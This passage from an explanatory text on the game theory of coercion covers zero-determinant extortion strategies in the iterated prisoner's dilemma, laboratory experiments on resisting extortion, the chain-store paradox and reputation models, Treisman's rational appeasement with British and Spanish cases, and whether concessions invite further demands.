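The target's position improves if resistance might lead the extortioner to change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the target to the responder in the ultimatum game, who might refuse a small share in the hope that the extortioner will lower χ. Resistance then means accepting a loss now for a possible gain later, as it did in the repeated deterrence game. Defecting every time loses the target about 0.91 a round compared with yielding, but if the extortioner eventually agrees to an equal split, the target gains about 1.09 in every round after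 that. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target that was sure of this result could hold out for up to seven rounds and still gain overall. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could hold out for 78. If the extortioner will never change its strategy, even one round of resistance is a waste.

### Unbending strategies

Press and Dyson fix the extortioner's strategy and let the target adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fix the target's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They look for target strategies that would make the extortioner choose a fair split, and they call these strategies *unbending*.

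An extortioner chooses χ and how strongly to react to each round's excess. (In the table, the extortioner divided the excess by 26, but a larger number would have produced the same ratio of gains.) An unbending strategy must meet two conditions. First, the strength of the extortioner's reactions must not affect either player's score, because against some targets an extortioner can raise its score by adjusting that strength. Second, the extortioner's score must fall whenever it raises χ. An extortioner that wants the highest score for itself then does best to lower χ to 1, which gives both players equal scores.

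Chen and Fu work through an example in the preprint, *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies* (2022). The target uses a *generous* zero-determinant strategy, which measures both scores from the payoff of mutual cooperation, here 3. It guarantees that

3 − target's score = 2 × (3 − extortioner's score)

One way for a target to resist an extortioner is to always cooperate after both players cooperate, and to cooperate 80% of the time after only the target defects, 30% of the time after only the extortioner defects, and 20% of the time after both defect. When cooperation breaks down, the target's average payoff falls twice as far below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, as the extortioner's does. The strategy still gives the extortioner a strong incentive to restore cooperation.

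Each player now enforces its own equation, and together the two equations determine both scores. The next table compares these scores with those for a target that always cooperates, listing the extortioner's score first.

| χ | Target always cooperates | Target is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
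| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

An extortioner that has been using χ = 3 against the unbending target gains 0.8 a round by offering an equal split, and the target gains 1.6. The extortioner couldn't score above 3 with any other kind of strategy either, because the target's equation means the target would also score above 3, and the two scores can never add up to more than 6.

The unbending target never scores more than the extortioner, and while χ stays at 3 it gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it could get by yielding. Refusing to yield therefore benefits the target only if the extortioner adapts. A target facing a fixed extortioner does best by yielding, and an extortioner facing a fixed unbending target does best by playing fair, so each side would prefer to be the one that cannot change.

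Chen and Fu identify several other kinds of unbending strategy, including one that other researchers had found by computer optimisation. Its user always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after defecting against a cooperator, and occasionally after mutual defection. An extortioner that can adjust only χ will become fair against any of these strategies. But when Chen and Fu let the learner use a wider range of strategies, some unbending strategies did not always lead it to cooperate. Depending on how it began, it could end up always defecting.

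Extortion can also fail because of the game's payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 3. A lone cooperator and a lone defector then total −1, while two defectors total 0. Against an extortioner with χ = 2, who holds its own payoff at twice the target's, a target might use *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeating a move that went well and changing one that went badly. The target then averages about −0.23 and the extortioner about −0.45, so the extortioner loses about twice as much as its target.

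### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people yield to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, with Press and Dyson's payoffs at 10 cents a point. The students did not know how many rounds there would be or that their opponent was a program. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one similar to the unbending strategy above. Each kind had a strong version, with a ratio of 3, and a mild version, with a ratio of 1.5. Against any of the four programs, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

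The extortionate programs earned more than every student they faced, but less than the generous programs did. The strong and mild extortioners averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, compared with 23.7 and 23.5 cents for the strong and mild generous programs. If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents. But they cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated.

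Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. That is close to the 1:3 ratio of cost to fine in many punishment experiments. But these programs could not learn, so the students gained nothing from resisting.

The students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated as the extortioners and offered similar rewards for cooperation, so a failure to work out what earned the most may not explain why they resisted extortioners. More than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Many may also have reciprocated out of habit, since students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. An extortioner defects often, so someone with this habit will often defect in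 return, even without noticing the unequal split. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses data from an experiment with hidden programs of this kind, points out that always cooperating gives the fairest result against a generous program and the most unequal one against an extortioner, and argues that selfish learning cannot fully explain how people adapt.

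Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the same strong programs with 256 students in China. They varied the length of the game (at least 60 or at least 500 rounds) and whether they told the students that the opponent was a fixed computer program. With two kinds of program, this made eight groups of 32.

Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew they were playing a program. Under those conditions, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing the extortioner raised their cooperation from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have got from mutual cooperation. The equation it enforced implies that the students averaged only about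 1.65 points a round over the whole game.

When the students did not know they were playing a program, the generous program earned more in both the short and the long games. These students' cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds. So a longer game helped the extortioner only if the students knew they were playing a program.

Students who know that an opponent is a fixed program have no reason to hope that resistance will change it. This fits the view of resistance as an investment. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that people care less about fairness when their opponent is a machine. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to tell players that they faced a human who had committed to a fixed strategy.

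### Extortioners with power or a prize

In two other experiments, people could become extortioners themselves. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players more power than others. In each group, a "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the other two with this person. In another 17 groups, the double player could not replace anyone.

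The researchers counted double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made it profitable for those partners to cooperate. With replacement, 13 of the 29 double players met this definition, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1 cents and the other double players in groups with replacement earned 22.1 cents.

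A single player who resisted such an extortioner risked losing their place. Double players replaced a single player about 51% of the time if that player had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer, and 17% of the time otherwise. The least cooperative single player in each group earned an average of €4.59 over the whole game if the double player was an extortioner, and €7.53 if not. Only a few single players resisted, and the extortioners usually replaced them soon. In questionnaires afterwards, many of the replaced players seemed to regret what they had done early in the game.

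In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 102 students play 49 rounds in pairs, with the same moves available to both players. Fifteen pairs played without a bonus. In 18 pairs, only one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In the other 18 pairs, either player could win it that way.

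Without the prize, players cooperated in 55% of rounds, and several behaved generously while none clearly behaved like extortioners. With the prize, players cooperated in 35% of rounds, and some behaved like extortioners. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, extortioners in all but one pair cooperated less as the game went on.

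The extortioners' partners did make extortion costly. Before the bonus, extortioners earned less than generous players in the pairs without a prize. But the average player with a prize at stake earned only about €2 less over the game than the average player without one, so the €10 bonus easily covered the losses an extortioner suffered from the partner's resistance. Becks and Milinski caution that these players were not extortioners in Press and Dyson's strict sense, because their scores only roughly followed the equation.

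The four experiments are consistent with one another if resistance works by making a fair split the extortioner's best option. For that to happen, the extortioner must be able to change its behaviour and must lose enough from resistance. The programs could not change their behaviour. The double players could avoid most of the loss by finding someone else, and the players competing for a bonus cared more about beating their partners than about what they earned in the game itself. People rarely tried extortion when the players were equals and had no prize to win. The experiments show that extortion is rare when resistance would make it unprofitable, but this is only indirect evidence that resistance reforms extortioners, because none of them shows an established extortioner giving in.

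### When extortion dies out

Even an extortioner that beats every opponent can do badly in an evolving population, because extortioners also meet one another. Neither will cooperate after mutual defection, so both end up with a payoff of 1. Hilbe and colleagues explain that more cooperative strategies can easily spread in a population made up only of extortioners.

With the payoffs above and χ = 3, someone who always cooperates gets 1.91 from an extortioner, while another extortioner gets only 1. Unconditional cooperators therefore do better when nearly everyone is an extortioner. But when nearly everyone cooperates, extortioners do better, because they get 3.73 from a cooperator, while cooperators get 3 from one another. If these are the only two strategies, they do equally well when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population.

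Extortioners cannot survive alongside the generous, unbending strategy from Chen and Fu's example. An unbending player gets 1.40 against an extortioner, while another extortioner would get 1. It gets 3 against another unbending player, while an extortioner would get 2.20. So unbending players do better on average, however common extortioners are, even though they lose every match against them.

Milinski notes that about 40% of players in several experiments were potential extortioners, and suggests that extortion cannot become much more common than this in a population. Milinski therefore estimates that about 40% of people might be potential extortioners "disguised as nice folks". But the experimenters had given these players a special opportunity or incentive to extort. In the 2016 experiment, the proportion of extortioners fell from 45% to 6% when double players could not replace their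 partners, so the 40% figure seems to reflect the experiments' rules more than a limit set by evolution.

Extortion can survive under special conditions. Hilbe and colleagues mention cases where extortioners stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their partners. Chen and Fu add cases where the population is small, so each player's success depends more on outdoing a few rivals. Extortioners would also do better if they could recognise one another and cooperate. *The Art of War* cites Adami and Hintze, who found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution but can succeed if players can identify their opponents and adjust to them.

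In the 204-strategy computer tournament in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the strategies that won the most matches were often extortionate but tended to get stuck in mutual defection. The strategies with the highest total scores did not extort one another, but they did extort many of the weaker ones. Among these strategies, extortion was profitable when used selectively, against opponents that gave in to it.

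### Shorter games and partners who can leave

Press and Dyson assumed that the game goes on indefinitely and that later rounds count as much as earlier ones. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, work out exactly which relations between payoffs a player can enforce when later rounds count for less. An extortioner corrects an imbalance in one round by adjusting its play in later ones, so those later rounds must count enough. With the payoffs above, it can enforce χ = 3 only if the discount factor is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. For χ = 2, the discount factor must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

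Perfect equality is even harder to enforce. Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit for tat guarantees equal payoffs only in an endless game without discounting. When early rounds count for more than later ones, a partner who defects in the first round gains an advantage that never quite disappears. They also find that a player trying to control the payoffs gains nothing from a long memory, because a strategy that looks back only one round can enforce any payoff relation that a longer-memory strategy can.

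McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extend this kind of control to games in which the situation changes from round to round. They propose an algorithm that lets a player learn, from experience alone, to keep both players' payoffs equal or nearly equal. A selfish partner can then raise its own payoff only by raising the other player's too. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (2026) describes players who confine the two payoffs to a chosen region instead of a line.

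The extortioner has this control only while the target stays in the game. In the model in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026), either player can end the relationship after any round, and both then earn nothing more. Kangas proves that, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no strategy in this game can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' total payoffs against every opponent. A target could defect in a round when the extortioner cooperates, collect 5 and leave before the extortioner could make up the loss.

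Whether leaving helps the target depends on what it could get elsewhere. If it would get nothing, walking away from an extortioner with χ = 3 loses it 1.91 a round, so the target may still give in. If it could find a partner who would split the gains equally, it would get 3 a round. Many targets would probably take that chance. Becks and Milinski asked players whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 ("I would very much like to") to 7 ("not at all"). Generous players got an average rating of 2.0 from their partners, while extortioners who had been the only ones eligible for the bonus got 5.1.

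## Reputation in front of many possible attackers

Most targets have more than one possible coercer. When a shop starts a price war against a new competitor, other firms considering opening nearby can watch. If the price war keeps them away, the shop may profit even if the first competitor never leaves. The game theorist Reinhard Selten examined this idea in 1978 and found a reason it should not work.

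### The chain-store paradox

Selten imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns, where each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, each earns 2 if the store shares the market peacefully and 0 if it starts a price war (Trockel, 1986, *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*).

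This is the deterrence game with different payoffs. The competitors are the coercers, and the store is the target, which yields by sharing the market. Compared with sharing, the store loses 2 in each town where it fights and gains 3 in each town whose competitor stays out. In one of Trockel's examples, the first seven competitors enter and face a price war, and the next nine stay out. By then the store has earned 45, already more than the 40 it would get by sharing all 20 markets.

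Backward induction leads to a different answer. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The 20th competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. In the 19th town, a price war would not keep the 20th competitor out, so the store shares there too, and the 19th competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one should still expect it to share.

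Selten accepted the logic but thought that a sensible store would fight in the early towns, and he called this conflict the chain-store paradox. The problem arises because everyone in the game knows how many towns there are. A target that meets the same rival indefinitely avoids it, because no encounter is known to be the last.

### A small doubt about the target

Selten's argument requires the coercers to be certain about the target's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, allow a little doubt. Their target is either tough, and would rather fight than yield even in a single encounter, or weak, and would rather yield. Only the target knows which it is, so a weak target may fight to pass for a tough one.

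Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern from a different kind of uncertainty. In their main model, the coercers think there is a small chance that the target follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every time. A target that follows no such rule can still act as if it does.

The following payoffs satisfy Kreps and Wilson's conditions:

| | Coercer gets | Weak target gets |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer stays away | 0 | 2 |
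| Coercer takes, target yields | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coercer takes, target fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Kreps and Wilson write b for the coercer's gain when the target yields, and set its payoff from a fight at b − 1. The coercer then does better to stay away if the chance of a fight is above b, here 0.5. (This is the threshold q\* from the deterrence game under another name.)

When only one coercer is left, a weak target will yield to it, so the chance of a fight is the chance that the target is tough. The coercer stays away if that chance is above 0.5.

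Now suppose two coercers are left, and the chance that the target is tough is 0.25. A weak target would like to fight the first to deter the second. But if weak targets always fought, the second would learn nothing from a fight and would take. In equilibrium, a weak target fights one time in three. The chance of a fight is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which leaves the first coercer indifferent between taking and staying away. After a fight, the chance that the target is tough rises to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which leaves the second coercer indifferent too. With two coercers left, the threshold is therefore 0.25, or 0.5².

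The threshold falls by half for each additional coercer. In general, with n coercers left, the next one stays away if the believed chance of toughness is above

bⁿ

If the chance that the target is tough is 1%, it lies between 0.5⁷ (about 0.8%) and 0.5⁶ (about 1.6%), so all coercers stay away until six remain. With 20 towns, a weak target keeps 14 goods worth 28 in total, whereas it would get nothing if the coercers were certain it was weak. With 1,000 towns, it would still lose control only in the last six. Even if the chance of toughness were one in a thousand, coercers would stay away until nine remained.

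Bolder coercers start challenging the target sooner. In the deterrence game with v = 4 and c = 2, b is 2/3, so a 1% chance that the target is tough stops protecting it once only 11 coercers remain.

### What a fight reveals, and what a surrender reveals

A tough target never yields in this equilibrium, so a single surrender proves that the target is weak. From then on, coercers assign zero probability to the target being tough. Selten's argument then applies to the remaining coercers, and all of them take.

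A fight is weaker evidence, because weak targets sometimes fight too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the target is tough after a fight is the chance before it divided by the overall chance of a fight. The table shows how a 1% reputation for toughness changes if every coercer from the sixth-last onwards takes and the target fights each time.

| Coercers left | Believed chance that target is tough | Threshold bⁿ | Chance of a fight if coercer takes | Coercer's best choice |
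|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 0.4% | 100% | Stay away |
| 7 | 1% | 0.8% | 64% | Stay away |
| 6 | 1% | 1.6% | 32% | Take |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50% | Either |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 50% | Either |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | Either |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | Either |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Either |

With eight or more coercers left, even a weak target would certainly fight, so the others would learn nothing from a fight. A surrender, though, would ruin the target's reputation. With six left, a weak target fights only about 31% of the time. If the target does fight, the others' estimate of the chance that it is tough rises from 1% to 3.1%.

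After that fight, the next coercer stays away half the time. The weak target lost 1 by fighting and gained an even chance of keeping a good worth 2, so it breaks even. If a coercer stays away, the others learn nothing about whether the target is tough. Their estimate of that chance stays the same while the threshold doubles, so the following coercer takes.

The weak target never has to fight to protect the first 14 goods, because every coercer can work out that the target is ready to fight if a good is taken. The target has to fight for its reputation only near the end, when the reputation is about to lose its value.

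In 1989, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result about a long-lived player, here the target, who meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the target is committed to fighting every time. If the target is patient enough, its average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to what it would get if it could publicly bind itself to fight.

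The proof depends on how often coercers can be wrong. A coercer takes only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than b. If the target fights anyway, coercers' estimate of the chance that the target is committed must rise by a factor of at least 1/b, a step Kreps and Wilson also use. With b = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 1%, the estimate at least doubles after each fight, so it passes 50% after six fights at most. A patient target can bear the losses from six fights, which rules out permanent surrender. When two rivals with known payoffs meet repeatedly, permanent surrender is always an equilibrium.

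### How far the argument extends

Reputation can deter coercers even when they all know that the target is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with this observation. Each coercer stays away because the target might fight to influence the others.

The target must care enough about the future for resistance to be worthwhile. With the payoffs above, Kreps and Wilson's weak target yields to the first coercer if its discount factor is below 1/3. The same threshold applies to fighting a single returning rival in the deterrence game with v = 4 and c = 2.

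Trockel doubts that resolving the paradox requires uncertainty about the target's type. In Trockel's version, the store chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the competitor has entered. Each competitor must guess what the store has decided, and if the store has fought seven times, the eighth competitor has good reason to guess that it will fight again. Trockel argues that the change in timing is harmless, since the store's choice matters only if the competitor enters. But the change also removes the store's chance to reconsider once a competitor has entered.

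Kreps and Wilson admit a different weakness in their approach. They suspect that a theorist could make the model predict almost anything by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough. Their result depends on coercers suspecting that the target likes to fight, and game theory doesn't explain why coercers should suspect this and not something else. Kreps and Wilson also have to exclude equilibria they consider implausible, in which coercers treat a fight as a sign of weakness.

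### When the coercer has a reputation too

If the same coercer keeps returning and its payoffs are known, the thresholds stay the same. The outcome changes if the coercer might also be tough, meaning it would rather fight than stay away. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. A weak target and a weak coercer may keep fighting, each hoping the other will give in first.

Kreps and Wilson calculate when the two sides are evenly matched in a version where either can give in at any moment. With the payoffs above, a target with a 1% chance of being tough is evenly matched with a coercer with a 10% chance. The target needs less of a reputation because it gains 2 by prevailing for every 1 it loses by fighting, while the coercer gains only as much as it loses. If the coercer's chance of being tough is only 5%, there is a 50% chance that it gives in at once. Otherwise the two sides fight until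 one gives in or both turn out to be tough.

Milgrom and Roberts think this closely resembles the price wars between two American coffee brands, Folger's and Maxwell House. Procter & Gamble was introducing Folger's into eastern markets where Maxwell House was already established. They suggest that the price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. They also mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later entrants.

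A reputation for toughness can deter attacks, but rivals may start fights to gain or keep one. *Better Feared than Loved* (Long 2015) models two rivals who divide a population's wealth according to how tough each seems. A fight destroys the current wealth, but the winner looks tougher afterwards. The less feared rival may attack because it has little to lose now and hopes to show that it is tougher than people think. If the rivals know their own strength, the more feared one may attack as well, because people would take peace as a sign of weakness.

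### Laboratory tests

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the reputation argument with a lending game. Each sequence lasted eight rounds. In each round, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers would earn more in a single round by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repaying more profitable. An ordinary borrower could repay in the early rounds to pass for one of these few, just as a weak target can fight to pass for a tough one.

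After many repetitions, the subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but borrowers repaid more often, and kept repaying longer, than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt show that this would be rational if lenders believed that an extra 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, beyond those with the special payoffs. They call this belief "homemade" because the subjects brought it with them to the experiment.

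Other experimenters reran the game with the same payoffs and got similar results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs could not explain the difference.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. One monopolist faced eight different competitors in turn. Weak monopolists, who would have earned more in any single round by sharing the market, often fought all the early competitors, even in sessions where the experimenters had not made any monopolist tough. The results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

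The sessions without tough monopolists are the most informative. Perhaps competitors suspected that some people like to fight, and weak monopolists took advantage of this suspicion. Or perhaps some monopolists really did like to fight, in which case the competitors were right to be suspicious and those monopolists were not bluffing.

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to test whether the number of coercers matters. A weak target got 160 by yielding and 70 by fighting. The experimenters told the coercers that a third of targets were tough, and each target faced either four coercers or eight. According to the model, a weak target should fight the early coercers much less often when there are only four, because there are fewer later coercers for a tough reputation to deter.

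Targets who faced four coercers fought early coercers as often as targets who faced eight did. Targets fought early coercers less often than the model predicts and later ones more often. They fought more as they gained experience, though some continued to play poorly.

Even so, coercers who had seen a target yield were significantly more likely to challenge it than those who had not. People seem to understand that a surrender invites attacks, but they don't calculate precisely how much a reputation is worth. The targets in Tingley and Walter's study also decided in advance what they would do if a coercer challenged them, as in Trockel's version of the game. People might find it harder to fight if they had to decide after being challenged.

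Threats can deter even when no later attackers are watching. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) set up markets with one monopolist and a single possible competitor. The threat of price cuts after entry discouraged competitors from entering and let monopolists charge high prices. The reduced prices stayed above the monopolist's costs, so such a threat is cheaper to carry out than a price war at a loss.

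### When fighting uses up the means to fight

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the target loses something by fighting one coercer but remains just as able to fight the next. Fighting often leaves a real army less able to fight again. When this happens, the political scientist Daniel Treisman shows in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), conceding to one coercer can be the best way to deter another.

The model has one target and two coercers, who act in turn. Each coercer can take something worth t from the target. If the target fights, it recovers the loss only if it is strong, but each side loses k by fighting whether the target is strong or weak. So far this is much like the chain-store game, and a weak target may fight the first coercer to deter the second. Treisman then assumes that a fight weakens the target, so that a strong target recovers only t/α in a second fight, where α is greater than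 1.

Let k = 1, t = 1.5 and α = 2, and suppose the second coercer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the target is strong. A strong target gains 0.5 by fighting the first coercer. It would then lose 1 in a second fight and recover only 0.75, so it will not fight again. The second coercer can work this out, so it takes from the target.

If the target concedes to the first coercer instead, it keeps its full strength. A strong target would then fight the second coercer, because it would lose 1 by fighting but recover 1.5. Taking would give the second coercer an 80% chance of losing 1 and a 20% chance of gaining 1.5, an average loss of 0.5, so it stays away. The strong target ends up with 1.5 by conceding to the first coercer and only 0.5 by fighting it, so it concedes. A weak target can therefore concede without revealing that it is weak.

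Let π be the believed chance that the target is strong. In this model, fighting the first coercer can reliably deter the second only if

αk ≤ t ≤ αkπ/(α − π)

If t is below this range, even a strong target would be too weakened to fight again. If t is above it, the second coercer has so much to gain that it would risk a fight. Conceding can deter the second coercer only if

k ≤ t ≤ the smaller of 2αk and kπ/(1 − π)

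The condition t ≤ 2αk ensures that a strong target would rather concede than fight both coercers. The table gives the two ranges for k = 1 and π = 0.8.

| How much a fight weakens the target (α) | Values of t at which fighting can deter | Values of t at which conceding can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1 to 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | None | 1 to 4 |

Some of the results favoring conceding depend on the strange belief that a target that fights the first coercer must be weak. Treisman acknowledges this and recalculates the conditions for observers who assume that such a target is strong. The range for conceding then shrinks to between 1 and 1.2 with α = 1.2, but stays the same with α = 2. So the argument for conceding is convincing when fights are very draining, but much less so otherwise.

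Conceding also deters only if observers already think the target is more likely than not to be strong. If they thought the chance was 1%, as in the chain-store example, conceding would deter nobody. Treisman replies that states often start with good reputations, since others can safely assume that a state will respond with force to an attack on its territory.

The model also implies that observers learn nothing about a target's strength from its surrender if even a strong target would have conceded. Treisman argues that the Vietnam War had become so costly that almost any rational government would have left, so an American withdrawal would have revealed little about American resolve. Treisman also doubts Ronald Reagan's warning that American credibility would collapse worldwide if the United States did not defeat the Sandinistas in Nicaragua, where it had little at stake.

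A target that expects to face more aggressive coercers later has more reason to concede now, even though fighting might impress them, because it will need its strength when they arrive. If the target can choose how much to demand, it should also demand less from those who lose least by fighting. For example, an empire might set lower taxes for its most warlike province.

### Imperial Britain and Habsburg Spain

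Treisman uses two empires to illustrate the model. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. A few years later it threatened to break a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America, and in 1902 it sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada. Britain gave way each time. It had much less to lose in these disputes than in a war across the Atlantic, and it was worried about France and Russia. From 1899 it was also fighting the Boer War, which at its height tied up 300,000 troops.

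If any concession revealed weakness, other rivals should have challenged Britain soon afterwards and expected it to give way. French and British expeditions did confront each other in 1898 at Fashoda, in Sudan, but the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

Early in the 17th century, the Duke of Lerma, chief minister to Philip III of Spain, made peace with England and a truce with the Dutch rebels. From 1618 the ministers who replaced him put Spain's prestige first. In 1625 the president of the Council of Finance wrote that the shortage of money was serious, but that it was "more important to preserve reputation".

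Spain sent troops to Bohemia, and the Dutch refused to renew the truce when it ended in 1621. Spain then fought over the succession in Mantua, in Italy. Funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt, partly because Spain had tried to raise more money for the wars.

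Treisman presents these cases as illustrations, not tests, and both have other possible explanations. France may have backed down at Fashoda because the British navy was stronger. Spain also suffered from droughts, plagues and economic depression. The Spanish case shows a cost the chain-store model leaves out, since money spent proving resolve in Italy could not be spent in the Netherlands.

Each coercer in Treisman's model acts only once, so the model does not cover whether the first one will return with further demands. Treisman suggests that, over a series of encounters, conceding can still help a state survive longer if each demand is limited. Conceding is never rational if a coercer wants to destroy the state immediately.

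### Do governments judge resolve from past conduct?

All these models assume that observers learn from what a target has done, but many political scientists have doubted that governments do. Tingley and Walter list Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press among the scholars who found that reputations had no apparent influence on how leaders behaved, even though leaders expected them to have some. Mercer argued in 1996 that governments tend to attribute an adversary's firmness to its character but its retreats to its circumstances, so an adversary can retreat without seeming weak. Press argued in 2005 that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its record.

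Evidence from individual cases is mixed. After a bombing killed American marines in Beirut in 1983, Secretary of State George Shultz claimed that failure in Lebanon would weaken the United States everywhere. Treisman, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, writes that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American resolve from the episode. But in 1996 Osama bin Laden called the American withdrawal from Beirut a sign of softness.

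Looking only at crises can make reputation seem less important than it is, as Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2015. If a reputation for toughness deters most coercers, few of them start a crisis. Those who do are those it didn't deter, which would explain why they seldom mention it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also argued that reputation and interests are hard to separate, because a state's past conduct is part of the evidence about what it cares about. In a statistical analysis of disputes, they found that a state's past conduct was closely connected to whether other states later started disputes with it. The connection also held for disputes that didn't resemble the earlier one, which fits Kreps and Wilson's model better than Treisman's argument that observers should judge each surrender by its circumstances.

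Barbara Walter had earlier found that governments could similarly deter later separatists by building a reputation for toughness. Much like the chain store, these governments face a series of groups with similar demands. Disputes between states are usually less uniform, which may be one reason the evidence about them is more mixed.

Survey experiments avoid the problem of unseen deterrence because researchers can vary a country's record while keeping everything else the same. In a 2021 experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, members of the American public judged countries' resolve. Past actions strongly influenced their judgments, but so did military capabilities, the stakes and the signals a country sent during the crisis. But the public doesn't decide whether to attack another country, and the leaders who do may know much more about its present strength.

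## Does giving in invite further demands?

A coercer that wins a concession knows how quickly the target gave in to its demand, even if other coercers don't notice, and it can then demand more. Conceding therefore brings peace only if the coercer will stop afterwards. A strong coercer has trouble making a credible promise to stop, because it would often gain by breaking it.

### When paying costs more than fighting

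Suppose a coercer demands a payment of 4, and the target would lose 7 by fighting. If the coercer will never return, the target should pay. But suppose there is a probability r that the coercer returns after a payment and makes the same demand once more, while a fight would end the matter for good. Without discounting, a target that would pay both times loses an average of

4 + 4r

Paying costs more than 7 on average if r is above 75%. At r = 50%, it costs 6, so paying is the better choice. At r = 90%, it costs 7.6, so the target should fight over a demand that it would meet if there were only one encounter.

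The second demand could also be larger than the first. The coercer could ask for almost 7, since the target would still rather give that up than fight. The first concession may also weaken the target, for example if the target hands over weapons or a defensible border. If the target would then lose 12 instead of 7 in a later fight, the coercer could demand almost 12. The table shows, for each case, how likely the coercer must be to return before the target does better by fighting at the start.

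| What may follow a payment of 4 | Average loss from paying | Fighting is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| One more demand for 4 | 4 + 4r | 75% |
| One more demand for almost 7 | about 4 + 7r | 43% |
| A demand for 4 after every payment | 4/(1 − r) | 43% |
| One more demand for almost 12, because paying weakened the target | about 4 + 12r | 25% |

In the last case, even a coercer who would be satisfied with 4 may end up in a fight. Once the target is weaker, the coercer will have the means and a reason to demand more, so the target has little cause to believe a promise to stop at 4.

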